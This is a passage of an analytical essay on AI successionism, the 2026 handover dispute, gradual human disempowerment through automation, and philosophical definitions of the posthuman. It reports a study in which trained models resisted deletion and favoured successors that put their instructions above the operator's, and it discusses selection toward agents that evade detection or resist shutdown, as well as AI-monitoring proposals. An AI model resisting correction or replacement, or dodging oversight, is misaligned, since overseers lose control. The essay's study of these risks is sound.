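The starting figure also matters. If half of the 1,000 developers wanted replacement, and the rates of automation stayed the same, learning that a developer automated AI research would raise the probability that it wanted replacement only from 50% to 56%. So two people who start with very different opinions of the AI industry can watch it build data centres for years and still disagree.

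So the useful evidence is conduct that a developer with one goal would readily accept and a developer with the other would resist. A developer that wanted only profit or cures could agree to stop at machines that people can still supervise, provided its competitors stopped too, but stopping there would defeat a successionist's purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune (2026)). This is only weak evidence against a replacement goal, because a developer gives up nothing by supporting a pause until the others agree to one.

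Anthropic has made more expensive choices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed reasons to doubt the company. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power and a new safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with a list that included delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list came at a substantial cost, and reports Amodei's remark that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

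These lists are better evidence of how careful Anthropic is than of whether it wants machines to replace us. A careless company might only want money, and a company that wanted machines to replace us might take great care to build the right successor. Even Anthropic's fiercest critics mostly accuse it of recklessness. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

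### If someone declared the goal

Some people who build AI would agree to the goal. In September 2025 Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Musk's xAI and think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on, because the AIs had been trained on human writing.

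Others at the symposium wanted different things. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and then let it control its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group would make the transition. Some transhumanists wanted to keep a version of humanity going. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella called him brave for coming, since most attendees disagreed with him.

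The symposium shows that successionists work at leading AI companies, but not how common they are. Faggella chose the guests, and people who like an idea are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. There seems to be no survey of a representative sample of AI researchers on whether they would accept humanity's replacement. According to Qureshi's summary, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on the people building AI in San Francisco, found that their motives include belief in a worthy successor, optimism about humanity's future, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". The summary doesn't include how many people hold each motive.

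The organisers let the Vox reporter attend only if she agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers, because the guests knew that most people consider their view taboo. If researchers at AI companies won't support the goal under their own names, a company would find it difficult to adopt it publicly.

Building machines to replace humanity would also require many people to cooperate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. A small group of believers can't pay for that themselves. They need employees, investors and paying customers, all of whom would have a reason to leave if the company announced that it wanted to replace humanity.

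Employees will tolerate a lot of risk. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, said he puts the probability of human extinction from misaligned AI within the decade above 10%, yet he still works there. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" (Business Today's *Machine vs. man*). People like Hubinger can tell themselves that they are making a dangerous technology safer. If their employer wanted humans gone, they would lose that reason to stay, and many would presumably resign, as Coxon did.

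Investors also tolerate risk when they can profit from it. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, a day after prominent scientists signed the statement accusing it of recklessness (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). Replacing workers might make those shares very valuable. But shareholders would gain nothing from human extinction, and if machines replaced humans only as decision-makers, shareholders would depend on the machines to respect their property. Investors had sold AI shares in September merely because the heads of the leading companies proposed to slow down.

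Customers give AI agents access to their files, code and bank accounts, which would be foolish if the maker hoped the agents would one day take over. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in September that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He may not act on this, but he clearly thinks his customers want to hear it.

A declared goal of replacing humanity would therefore probably fail, at least while the machines still depend on people to pay for them. But a successionist inside a company only needs colleagues to agree to build the next model, which they already do for their own reasons, whether or not they share the goal.

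### The handover dispute

In November 2026 the industry had to respond to the goal of a *handover*, the deliberate transfer of major social decisions from humans to AI. This goal is much milder than extinction because AI would replace humans as decision-makers, but people could go on living, perhaps very well.

On 25 November Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei. According to Yeni Şafak, they believe that humans will and should safely hand over authority, and should not fight to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the executives it described as opposing this view work for Anthropic's competitors. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that people who hold it don't always think it is good.

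The report also mentions a slide from several years ago that became public during a lawsuit. Lovely attributes it to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had asked what the company's vision of a better world was and added in parentheses "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is hard to interpret because a ruler would be in charge, but a god in a box would be under someone's control. Kaplan may also have been joking. The slide shows that the thought had occurred to someone senior, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans now.

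Amodei rejected the report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he would not give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to government by AI. He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

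Leaders of rival companies had already opposed handing control to AI. Sam Altman had said earlier in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei replied that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. His criticism is fair, because his competitors also sell systems that automate more and more tasks. By the same standard, his own denial is weak evidence until Anthropic has to give up something valuable to keep people in charge.

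Lovely thinks the quarrel misses the main issue. He sees all the leading laboratories as part of one "Obsoleting Project", a race to build a machine that makes people obsolete. He argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a machine at all, while companies ask the public only how to adjust it. Anthropic, for example, helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei told CBS that he was open to "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, and said this would take years. Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as next year.

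The mismatch in timing is the best part of Lovely's argument. If both of Amodei's estimates are right, the machines will come before the democratic control. Lovely is less convincing when he says that nobody would vote for the technology. He may be right, but he offers no evidence about how people would vote, and they might accept it for cheaper medicine and shorter working hours.

Lovely also uses "replace" more broadly than Amodei does. His evidence is strongest on work, where Amodei has said plainly that AI can substitute for human labour in general, but Amodei's denial is about government. Both men can be right if AI companies intend to build machines that do people's jobs while people stay in charge. Whether people can stay in charge once machines do their jobs is a separate question, which the companies' good intentions don't settle.

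Lovely accepts that people might reasonably let machines take over particular decisions. For example, if robot surgeons were much safer than human ones, it could become wrong to let a human operate when a robot was available. He objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone. He adds that Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all cited Iain Banks's *Culture* novels as a guiding vision. People in these novels have great personal freedom, while vastly superior AIs make the major decisions. The novels depict a handover that went well, though admiring them doesn't commit anyone to bringing one about.

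Mowshowitz, by contrast, believes that most AI companies and their leaders don't want a handover, but that none has a plan for how people could stay in charge of superintelligent machines. He sums this up as "The Plan is No Plan". The only better alternative to a handover that he knows of is not to build such machines.

The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has offered something closer to a plan. He wants people to use trustworthy AIs to monitor the others, so that the trustworthy ones stay ahead and any hostile AI remains too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but says it would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak himself thinks people will lose control on the present path. These problems don't prove that no plan could work, and Mowshowitz presents his conclusion as his own reading of the ideas so far.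 But the companies are building the machines now and say they want people to remain in control, so they should have to explain how people would do so.

If Mowshowitz is right, the companies resemble Tegmark's engineer more than Faggella. They don't want to harm humanity, but they are building the machines without knowing how to keep people safe. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that organisations tend to hasten the machine future, whatever goal they started with. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told The New York Times that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

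## How machines could replace people without anyone intending it

AI could replace people as workers, and later as decision-makers, even if every developer opposed it. A firm gives a task to a machine because the machine is cheaper. Its rivals do the same to keep their customers. As this spreads, firms and governments need people less, so people find it harder to influence them.

### When a machine gets the task

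Machines rarely take over a whole job at once, so economists often study automation task by task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, analyse how automation moves tasks from workers to machines and how new tasks bring work back. In models of this kind, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine's cost per unit of output falls below the wage cost per unit:

machine's hourly cost ÷ its hourly output < hourly wage ÷ worker's hourly output.

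A slower machine can still replace a person at a task if it is cheap enough to run. Mistakes also cost money, and for AI they often matter more than the running cost.

Take an insurer whose claims handlers earn $30 an hour and settle six claims an hour, so each claim costs $5 in wages. They get 2% of claims wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer $60 to put right. An AI system costs only $0.50 a claim but gets 10% wrong. (These figures are invented.) The full costs per claim are:

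Handler: $5.00 + (2% × $60) = $6.20
AI: $0.50 + (10% × $60) = $6.50

The handlers keep the task, although their wages are ten times the price of the AI. If the AI's error rate falls to 9%, its full cost drops to $5.90 and the firm gives it the task. So a small gain in reliability can lead many similar firms to hand a task from people to AI at about the same time, after years of no apparent change.

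The insurer could also have a handler check the AI's decisions. Suppose a check takes two minutes, costs $1, and catches three quarters of the mistakes.

| AI's error rate | Handler alone | AI alone | AI with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.20 | $6.50 | $3.00 |
| 2% | $6.20 | $1.70 | $1.80 |

At first, it is cheapest for an insurer to keep a person in charge of the AI that handles claims. Once the AI is as accurate as the human claims handlers, the insurer saves ten cents a claim by dropping the human check. Nobody at the company has to believe that AI should run without supervision. The insurer's calculation also leaves out most of what the claimant loses from a wrong decision, so firms may drop human checks sooner than the public would like.

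An insurer that kept paying $6.20 while its rivals paid $1.70 would have to charge more or earn less. Wages across the economy need not fall, though, because cheaper insurance might sell better and the insurer might hire people for other tasks. But displaced workers have to move into the remaining tasks, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) explains why this gets harder as automation continues. In an economy with 100 equal tasks, automating the first ten leaves about 11% more workers for each remaining task. When only 20 tasks are left, automating ten more doubles the number of workers for each. In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is roughly right, good wages in the early years are poor evidence of what wages will be later.

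### What steers invention

The tasks that machines can do cheaply depend partly on what inventors choose to work on, and those choices respond to prices, taxes and research funding. Economists call this directed technical change.

Suppose inventors could offer the insurer either of two products. The first is an AI that replaces the handlers and gets 8% of claims wrong, for a full cost of $5.30 a claim. The second is an assistant that costs $0.50 a claim and lets a handler work twice as fast with the usual 2% error rate, for a full cost of $4.20. Compared with handlers working alone, replacement saves $0.90 a claim and assistance saves $2.00.

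A 20% payroll tax would raise the wage cost of an unassisted claim from $5 to $6. Replacing the handlers would then save $1.90 per claim, and assisting them would save $2.50. The tax would more than double the saving from replacement but raise the saving from assistance by only 25%. Assistance still saves more in this example, but slightly different numbers could easily reverse that. A government could encourage assistance instead by taxing wages less and machines more, or by paying for research into tools that workers would use.

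Like taxes, the cost of regulation falls mainly on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people must comply with minimum wages and safety standards, while few equivalent rules apply to AI systems. Some of this difference is justified, since software doesn't need protection from dangerous machinery, but the rules still raise the cost of employing people.

Expectations can have a similar effect. If firms think AI will soon do a kind of work, they have less reason to train people for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. This would probably affect beginners first, because a firm that trains a beginner is paying now for work it wants done later.

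General-purpose AI is harder to steer toward assisting workers than a loom is, because the same model that drafts decisions for a claims handler can issue them without the handler. Funding "assistive" AI may therefore also produce systems that replace workers. Rules about where firms may use a system without human approval might work better than attempts to control what people invent.

### When institutions stop needing people

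*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that institutions need people for. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. The second source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

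Firms make what people want because people earn wages and spend them on it. American consumers account for roughly 70% of the country's spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, less income would go to workers and firms would have less reason to please them. Strikes would also stop working once an employer could replace the strikers with software.

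Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today through shares or government payments, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very productive. Relative disempowerment would replace humans as economic decision-makers, but only absolute disempowerment threatens the species. The absolute kind also requires a machine economy that can sustain itself without human labour.

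Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolution in their argument about culture. Ideas spread from person to person, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from each other's output could keep an idea circulating without human believers. The researchers give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, the writing became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows how the process might start but gives little evidence of how far it could go.

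States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Governments could instead tax the profits of companies that run AI, and AI could do much of the work of the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

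The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it hasn't tested what happens when a state doesn't need its people to work and pay taxes. Retired people are another partial counterexample. Their labour is no longer necessary, yet many countries pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger people love them or expect to grow old themselves.

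Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another shifts the burden between them. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, just as the state was coming to depend less on them. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax.

The argument requires three conditions. First, AI must become cheaper or better than people in nearly all the roles that institutions rely on, because a government that still needs human soldiers has to keep them loyal. Second, institutions must have served people largely because they needed them, and laws and habits must be too weak to keep institutions doing so once the need is gone. Third, people must fail to secure their position while they still have influence. The first condition is a forecast about technology.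 The second seems partly true, and Norway's example suggests that how far it holds depends on what a country was like beforehand.

### Selection among machines

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe what happens to institutions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, asks which AI systems would come to dominate such a world. He argues from two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this.

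The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: each generation resembles the one before it.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three fairly easily. Firms use different systems for different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers buy more of some products than others.

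Suppose half of all AI agents follow the rule "don't break the law" and the other half follow "don't get caught breaking the law", an example from Hendrycks. The second kind has more options, so it sometimes earns more. If firms copy it 10% more often in each generation, then after 20 generations its share is:

1.1²⁰ ÷ (1.1²⁰ + 1) = 6.73 ÷ 7.73 = 87%.

After 50 generations it is over 99%. Firms in this example copied whatever worked, without anyone asking for criminal software. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to shutdown, arguing that a system that has become part of everything a company does is more likely to survive than one that is easy to turn off.

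But Lewontin's conditions establish only that selection will happen, not which traits it will favour. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and have mostly made them friendlier, because they chose which dogs would have puppies. If courts fined firms enough to make them copy the "don't get caught" agents 10% less often, those agents would disappear by the same arithmetic.

So Hendrycks's argument also depends on harmful traits remaining profitable despite fines and lost customers. This is most plausible where people can't see the harm. For example, human raters who try to reward an AI for correct answers actually reward answers they believe are correct, and these differ more when the AI knows more than the raters do. Hendrycks also notes that the chess computer Deep Blue followed rules its programmers could inspect, while later systems taught themselves and became better but harder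 to understand. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it falls far short of showing that they would tolerate deceit. Hendrycks accepts that enough worldwide coordination to restrain the race between developers could stop the process.

### An experiment on AI successors

People have a harder time directing selection if AI systems help decide what the next generation is like. Anthropic already gives Claude much of the work of developing new models. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself affects what it would pass on.

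Hao and Ho took five publicly available models and trained separate versions of each to use "I" to mean one of five things: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a single running copy, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues. These included statements about facts such as when the "I" would end, but Hao and Ho filtered out any wish, intention or value judgement. The training included no statement that the model should protect or copy itself.

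The trained versions nevertheless became more protective of whatever they had learned to call "I". Versions that identified with their weights, for example, rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The trained versions were often more willing to accept other changes, and did not become more resistant to change in general.

In one test about successors, the model had built a more capable replacement and had to choose how to configure it. The replacement could be a continuation of the old model, an independent system that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or an independent system that followed the operator. In another test, the model prepared training data with equal shares of six self-descriptions and could raise one to half the total.

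| What "I" refers to | Made successor its continuation | Put itself above the operator | Left successor to follow the operator | Raised its own self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% | n/a |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running copy | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

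The large changes in the first test occurred where the successor could share the "I". A new model can have the same goal even though its weights are new. The results of the second test are a little less clear. The original models also changed the mix in 67% of their answers, although none of the six descriptions was theirs, so changing the mix doesn't by itself indicate self-interest. The better evidence is that when the trained versions increased a description's share, they chose their own 74% to 99% of the time, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

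A third test gave a similar result for the original models. They kept their own preferences in 98% of answers when asked to choose a successor's configuration, though none of the four options left the decision to the operator.

These results come from hypothetical multiple-choice questions. No model had tools or access to a real successor, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the answers predict behaviour. They trained each version only once, on a small set of artificial dialogues, and another AI classified the answers. The untrained models' 96% is also reassuring, because it suggests that following the operator is the usual answer until someone changes the self-description. The worry is that a developer could write a sentence about what a model is, without thinking about self-preservation, and affect what the model recommends for its successor.

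### Why people might accept the loss

People might see all this happening and decide it is worth it. In *Would You Press This Button?*, a New York Times column of 18 October 2026, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button. Pressing it would make China the world's leading power, so far ahead that Americans could barely understand what was happening in science or politics, and they could never take control back. In return, they would be richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, and might not have to work.

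Klein argues that some AI developers offer a similar bargain, with AI in China's place, as the outcome they hope for. Even Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in protest, told the television host Jon Stewart that he believed in the utopia. He expected that nobody would have a job and that a fully automated economy would provide everyone with an income.

Klein expects a series of small decisions that each look sensible, rather than a single choice to replace humanity, which most people would probably hesitate to make. A company delegates some management to AI because its competitors have, and an army delegates battlefield decisions because AI is faster. He also gives the example of Muse, an assistant from Meta that had led Apple's app charts for weeks. People can give it access to their email, calendar and bank accounts so that it can act for them. Each user gets the convenience immediately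 and gives up very little, while any loss of control over society comes later and affects everyone.

In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) replies that Klein sees the bargain from the viewpoint of an intellectual elite. Klein's father, a retired mathematician, had watched OpenAI's systems solve two central problems of his field in an afternoon. That is a real loss to him, but most people have always depended on experts they can't follow. Fondacaro thinks the institutions and markets around AI matter more than how clever it becomes.

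Fondacaro is right that understanding has never been widely shared, but people can have some control over things they don't understand. A voter who can't follow monetary policy can still help remove the government that runs it, and Klein's button would take away that power too. Fondacaro's emphasis on institutions therefore makes Klein's worry more specific, because people would need elections and markets to refuse the next small decision.

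### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will slip out of human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of getting people and organisations to change how they work.

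Hospitals show why the last step can take so long. A tool from the software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for an early warning. Mistakes like this make people cautious, and regulators often require them to be. Of about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Even where safety matters less, people may use AI for only a little of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

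That figure is now more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Klein describes a test in which physicists gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a specialist. The best system solved 98% of them for under $3 each. At first the physicists thought it had done worse, but some of the mistakes turned out to be their own. By the insurer's reasoning, a university would hand such problems to AI immediately. But the university would still need someone to decide which problems were worth solving, and the test doesn't measure how many physicists have changed how they work.

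Evidence from AI companies is mixed. At Anthropic, engineers' code output has risen far more than the pace of AI progress. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view in AI Snake Oil that other bottlenecks remain when one kind of work becomes much easier. They also expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI. Anthropic, however, has already automated most of the oversight of its agents. This is only one company, and not a typical employer, but its example suggests that people may automate the work of control as well.

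Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on timing. If change takes decades, people can pass laws and correct mistakes along the way. Their case is weaker on where the change ends, because they say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. People could still lose their influence, even if it happens slowly.

### Ownership, votes and new work

Another reason for optimism is that people own the machines. If AI did all the work, its profits would still belong to shareholders, and voters could tax those profits. This could prevent poverty and might make most people rich. But owners and voters would both rely on the state to enforce property and tax laws, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to depend less on them. Shares are also unevenly distributed, and people who own none would depend entirely on their vote.

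New jobs would protect people more directly, by keeping them necessary. Few farmers two centuries ago could have guessed how their descendants would earn a living. New tasks in which people have an advantage raise labour's share of income, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Over the long run, new tasks have roughly kept pace with automation. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades before 2019, automation displaced workers faster and the reinstatement effect weakened.

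*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives reason to expect a further gap, because new tasks require training, regulation and reorganised firms, which all take longer than improving software. In the model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 60% of income if new tasks balance automation and at about 40% if no new tasks appear. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how much labour's share could depend on new work.

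Even at the lower figure, workers needn't become poorer. If total income doubled from $100 to $200 while labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, workers would receive $80 instead of $60. But they would go from earning more than the owners of capital to earning much less, so they could begin to lose relative power without feeling poor.

History is a weaker guide if AI can also do the new tasks that automation creates. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both. People might still prefer a human nurse or priest, which could support many jobs. But those jobs would protect people's incomes better than their power, unless the workers could also withhold something that firms or governments needed.

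In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and their expectations alone can change events, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

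Kulveit and colleagues think competition and lobbying would wear down resistance, but they don't model how people might win. Jedlička is right that this leaves out a large part of the story. He instead expects fear of advanced AI to cause severe social disruption, perhaps before the AI arrives. If people's influence comes from being needed, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, opposition has its best chance early, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

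## Would a world of successor machines be post-human?

If that opposition failed and machines took over, many people would call the result a post-human world, roughly one whose leading agents descend from humans or from things humans made but are no longer human. However, writers use incompatible tests for what counts as "no longer human". A healthy 170-year-old is posthuman by one test, and most people alive today may be posthuman by another.

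### Capacities beyond the human range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the word by what a being can do. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being posthuman if it has at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities, without claiming that the list is complete:

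- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as understanding music or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond suitably to events and other people.

By Bostrom's test, a being needs only one post-human capacity to count as post-human. Healthspan is one such capacity. Some people already stay healthy and active until 70, so a post-human healthspan has to reach far beyond that. In Bostrom's illustration, someone who has just turned 170 feels stronger than ever. If everyone took a pill that had this effect and otherwise lived as they do now, their world would be post-human by that test, although machines had replaced nobody.

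It is less clear that successor machines would count as posthuman. A superintelligence far exceeds human cognition by definition, so it qualifies if a machine can be a "being" in Bostrom's sense. But in *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom equates a posthuman with "a radically enhanced human", and developers don't make language models by enhancing humans.

### A changed understanding of the human

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), uses the word "posthuman" so differently from Bostrom that he warns his readers about it in a footnote. Herbrechter, in *Posthumanism* (2011), names her among the first academics to treat the subject systematically. Her approach belongs to what scholars call critical posthumanism.

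Hayles criticises liberal humanism, the Enlightenment picture of a person as a rational individual who has free will and owns himself. When Damiani (2025) interviewed her for *When We Became Posthuman*, she granted that this picture was an improvement on serfdom, but she thinks people should rethink much of it. Much human thinking happens without consciousness and may not follow logic. Every body depends on the bacteria living in it, so a person is partly a collective. And when people act together with AI systems, it is hard to say how much of the outcome comes from anyone's free will. In this sense, people become posthuman when they stop understanding themselves in the old way, which doesn't require anyone to die or get an implant.

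In Hayles's sense, we are already posthuman, but that should not reassure anyone who fears that machines will take over. Her work is more relevant to one route to replacement, moving minds into computers. She argues that information always depends on a body of some kind, and she uses Moravec's dream of making this move as an example of forgetting that. If she is right, much of a person might not survive the move.

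### Descent and independence

The philosopher David Roden tries to avoid relying on any list of human qualities. He thinks that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, starts instead from the "Wide Human", the system of biological humans together with their languages, laws, cities and machines. A thing belongs to this system as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something to it, as mobile phones, toothbrushes and farm animals do.

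Roden then defines a "wide human descendant" as the result of a technically mediated process caused by either:

1. a part of the Wide Human; or
2. another wide human descendant.

Suppose engineers build an AI, which designs a second AI, which designs a third. All three are wide human descendants, even if no person ever looks at the last two.

By Roden's *disconnection thesis*, a descendant is posthuman if and only if technical change has taken it out of the Wide Human, or it descends from something that left that way. To leave, it must be able to function and replicate outside the human network. Descent alone can't be enough, because a new phone is also a descendant. A pig that escapes into a forest presumably doesn't count either, because no technical change made its escape possible.

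Roden developed the thesis in his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he explains that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise every discarded phone would be posthuman. An agent in his sense has to maintain itself and exploit the world to survive, but it doesn't have to be a person. The reviewer of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that it need not be a moral agent either, so it might be impossible to include posthumans in a human moral community. Roden doesn't claim that posthumans would be an improvement. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Dr. David Roden* notes that one can accept his thesis and still oppose making them.

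Roden objects that Bostrom's test misses beings that have changed enormously without being enhanced. One of his examples is the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek*, whose members have lost most of their capacity for reflection, though the collective is very powerful. Bostrom could reply that the collective meets his test for cognition. Roden's other example is harder to answer. He imagines descendants who give up language, and with it any belief that a sentence could express, and who gain a kind of thinking for which we have no concept. It is hard to see how anyone would place them above or below the human maximum.

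In 2013 Roden judged that no existing type of AI was post-human, because it needed people to build and maintain it and human artefacts to power it. AI now writes much of the code for its own successors, but it still runs on chips and electricity from human industry, so his judgment holds. Whether machines could ever do without that industry depends on energy and materials.

The thesis is weakest when disconnection is gradual, which is where people would most want to use it. Roden expects that disconnection might happen by degrees, and he concedes that he has no criteria for when it occurs. A network of data centres that needed people for one spare part a year would be nearly independent, but nobody could say exactly when it had disconnected. The thesis also applies to beings, not to worlds. If a few machines settled on Mars and maintained themselves, they would be posthuman, but Earth would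 be as human as before.

### Extinction with and without successors

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, calls the end of our species extinction whether or not machines remain to carry on civilisation. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres defines "pro-extinctionism" as the claim that humanity should go extinct by being replaced with some form of posthuman.

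Some successionists would object to calling such a world post-human. The researcher who told Vox that he was okay with no humans surviving also thought that the human spirit would live on in AI. This disagreement can make a forecast ambiguous. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that humans will die out and leave successors, and a 5% chance that they will die out and leave none. She could honestly put the probability of human extinction at 15%, or at 5% if she counts the successors as a continuation of humanity. A treaty against "human extinction" would have the same problem, because a company planning a gentle replacement could argue that the treaty didn't apply to it.

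Torres's usage is clearer, since a species with no living members is extinct whatever came after it. But extinction with successors doesn't involve the same loss as extinction without them. Someone who wants there to be human beings loses in both cases, while someone who mainly wants science and music to continue might lose very little if the successors cared about science and music.

### What would make a successor a continuation of humanity

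Causal descent from humans is the weakest tie between successor machines and humanity. Scott Alexander's paperclip maximizer descends from us as much as any machine could, but few people would see it as carrying on anything of ours.

Training on human text is a closer tie, because the machine takes in what people wrote. But writing records only part of a life. Hayles observes that people learn to coordinate words with their breathing, and that speaking words aloud is connected to how they make us feel. A language model produces the words without breath or emotion. Human writing also contains much cruelty, so a machine could learn from all of it and still not care about anything human readers value.

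Shared values seem closer to what most people would want in an heir, but they can't be enough. Aliens who happened to have the same values would be good neighbours, but they wouldn't be a continuation of humanity. Successor machines would have to get their values from us, and people would first have to agree on which values to pass on.

Memory might be a better reason than general knowledge to consider a machine humanity's heir. A machine that remembers a particular childhood in Lagos has a tie to humanity that a machine with an encyclopedia lacks. Consciousness matters a great deal to whether anyone is there to enjoy the future, but it would not make a machine our heir any more than it would make an alien our heir.

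A machine could have some of these ties without the others, and each comes in degrees. Dan Hendrycks's formula could in principle combine several of them into a share of humanity's "pattern", but it doesn't specify how large a share would make a machine our continuation. Requiring descent and either values or memory seems reasonable, but other people could just as reasonably draw the line elsewhere, so it is unclear how far the facts can settle the matter.

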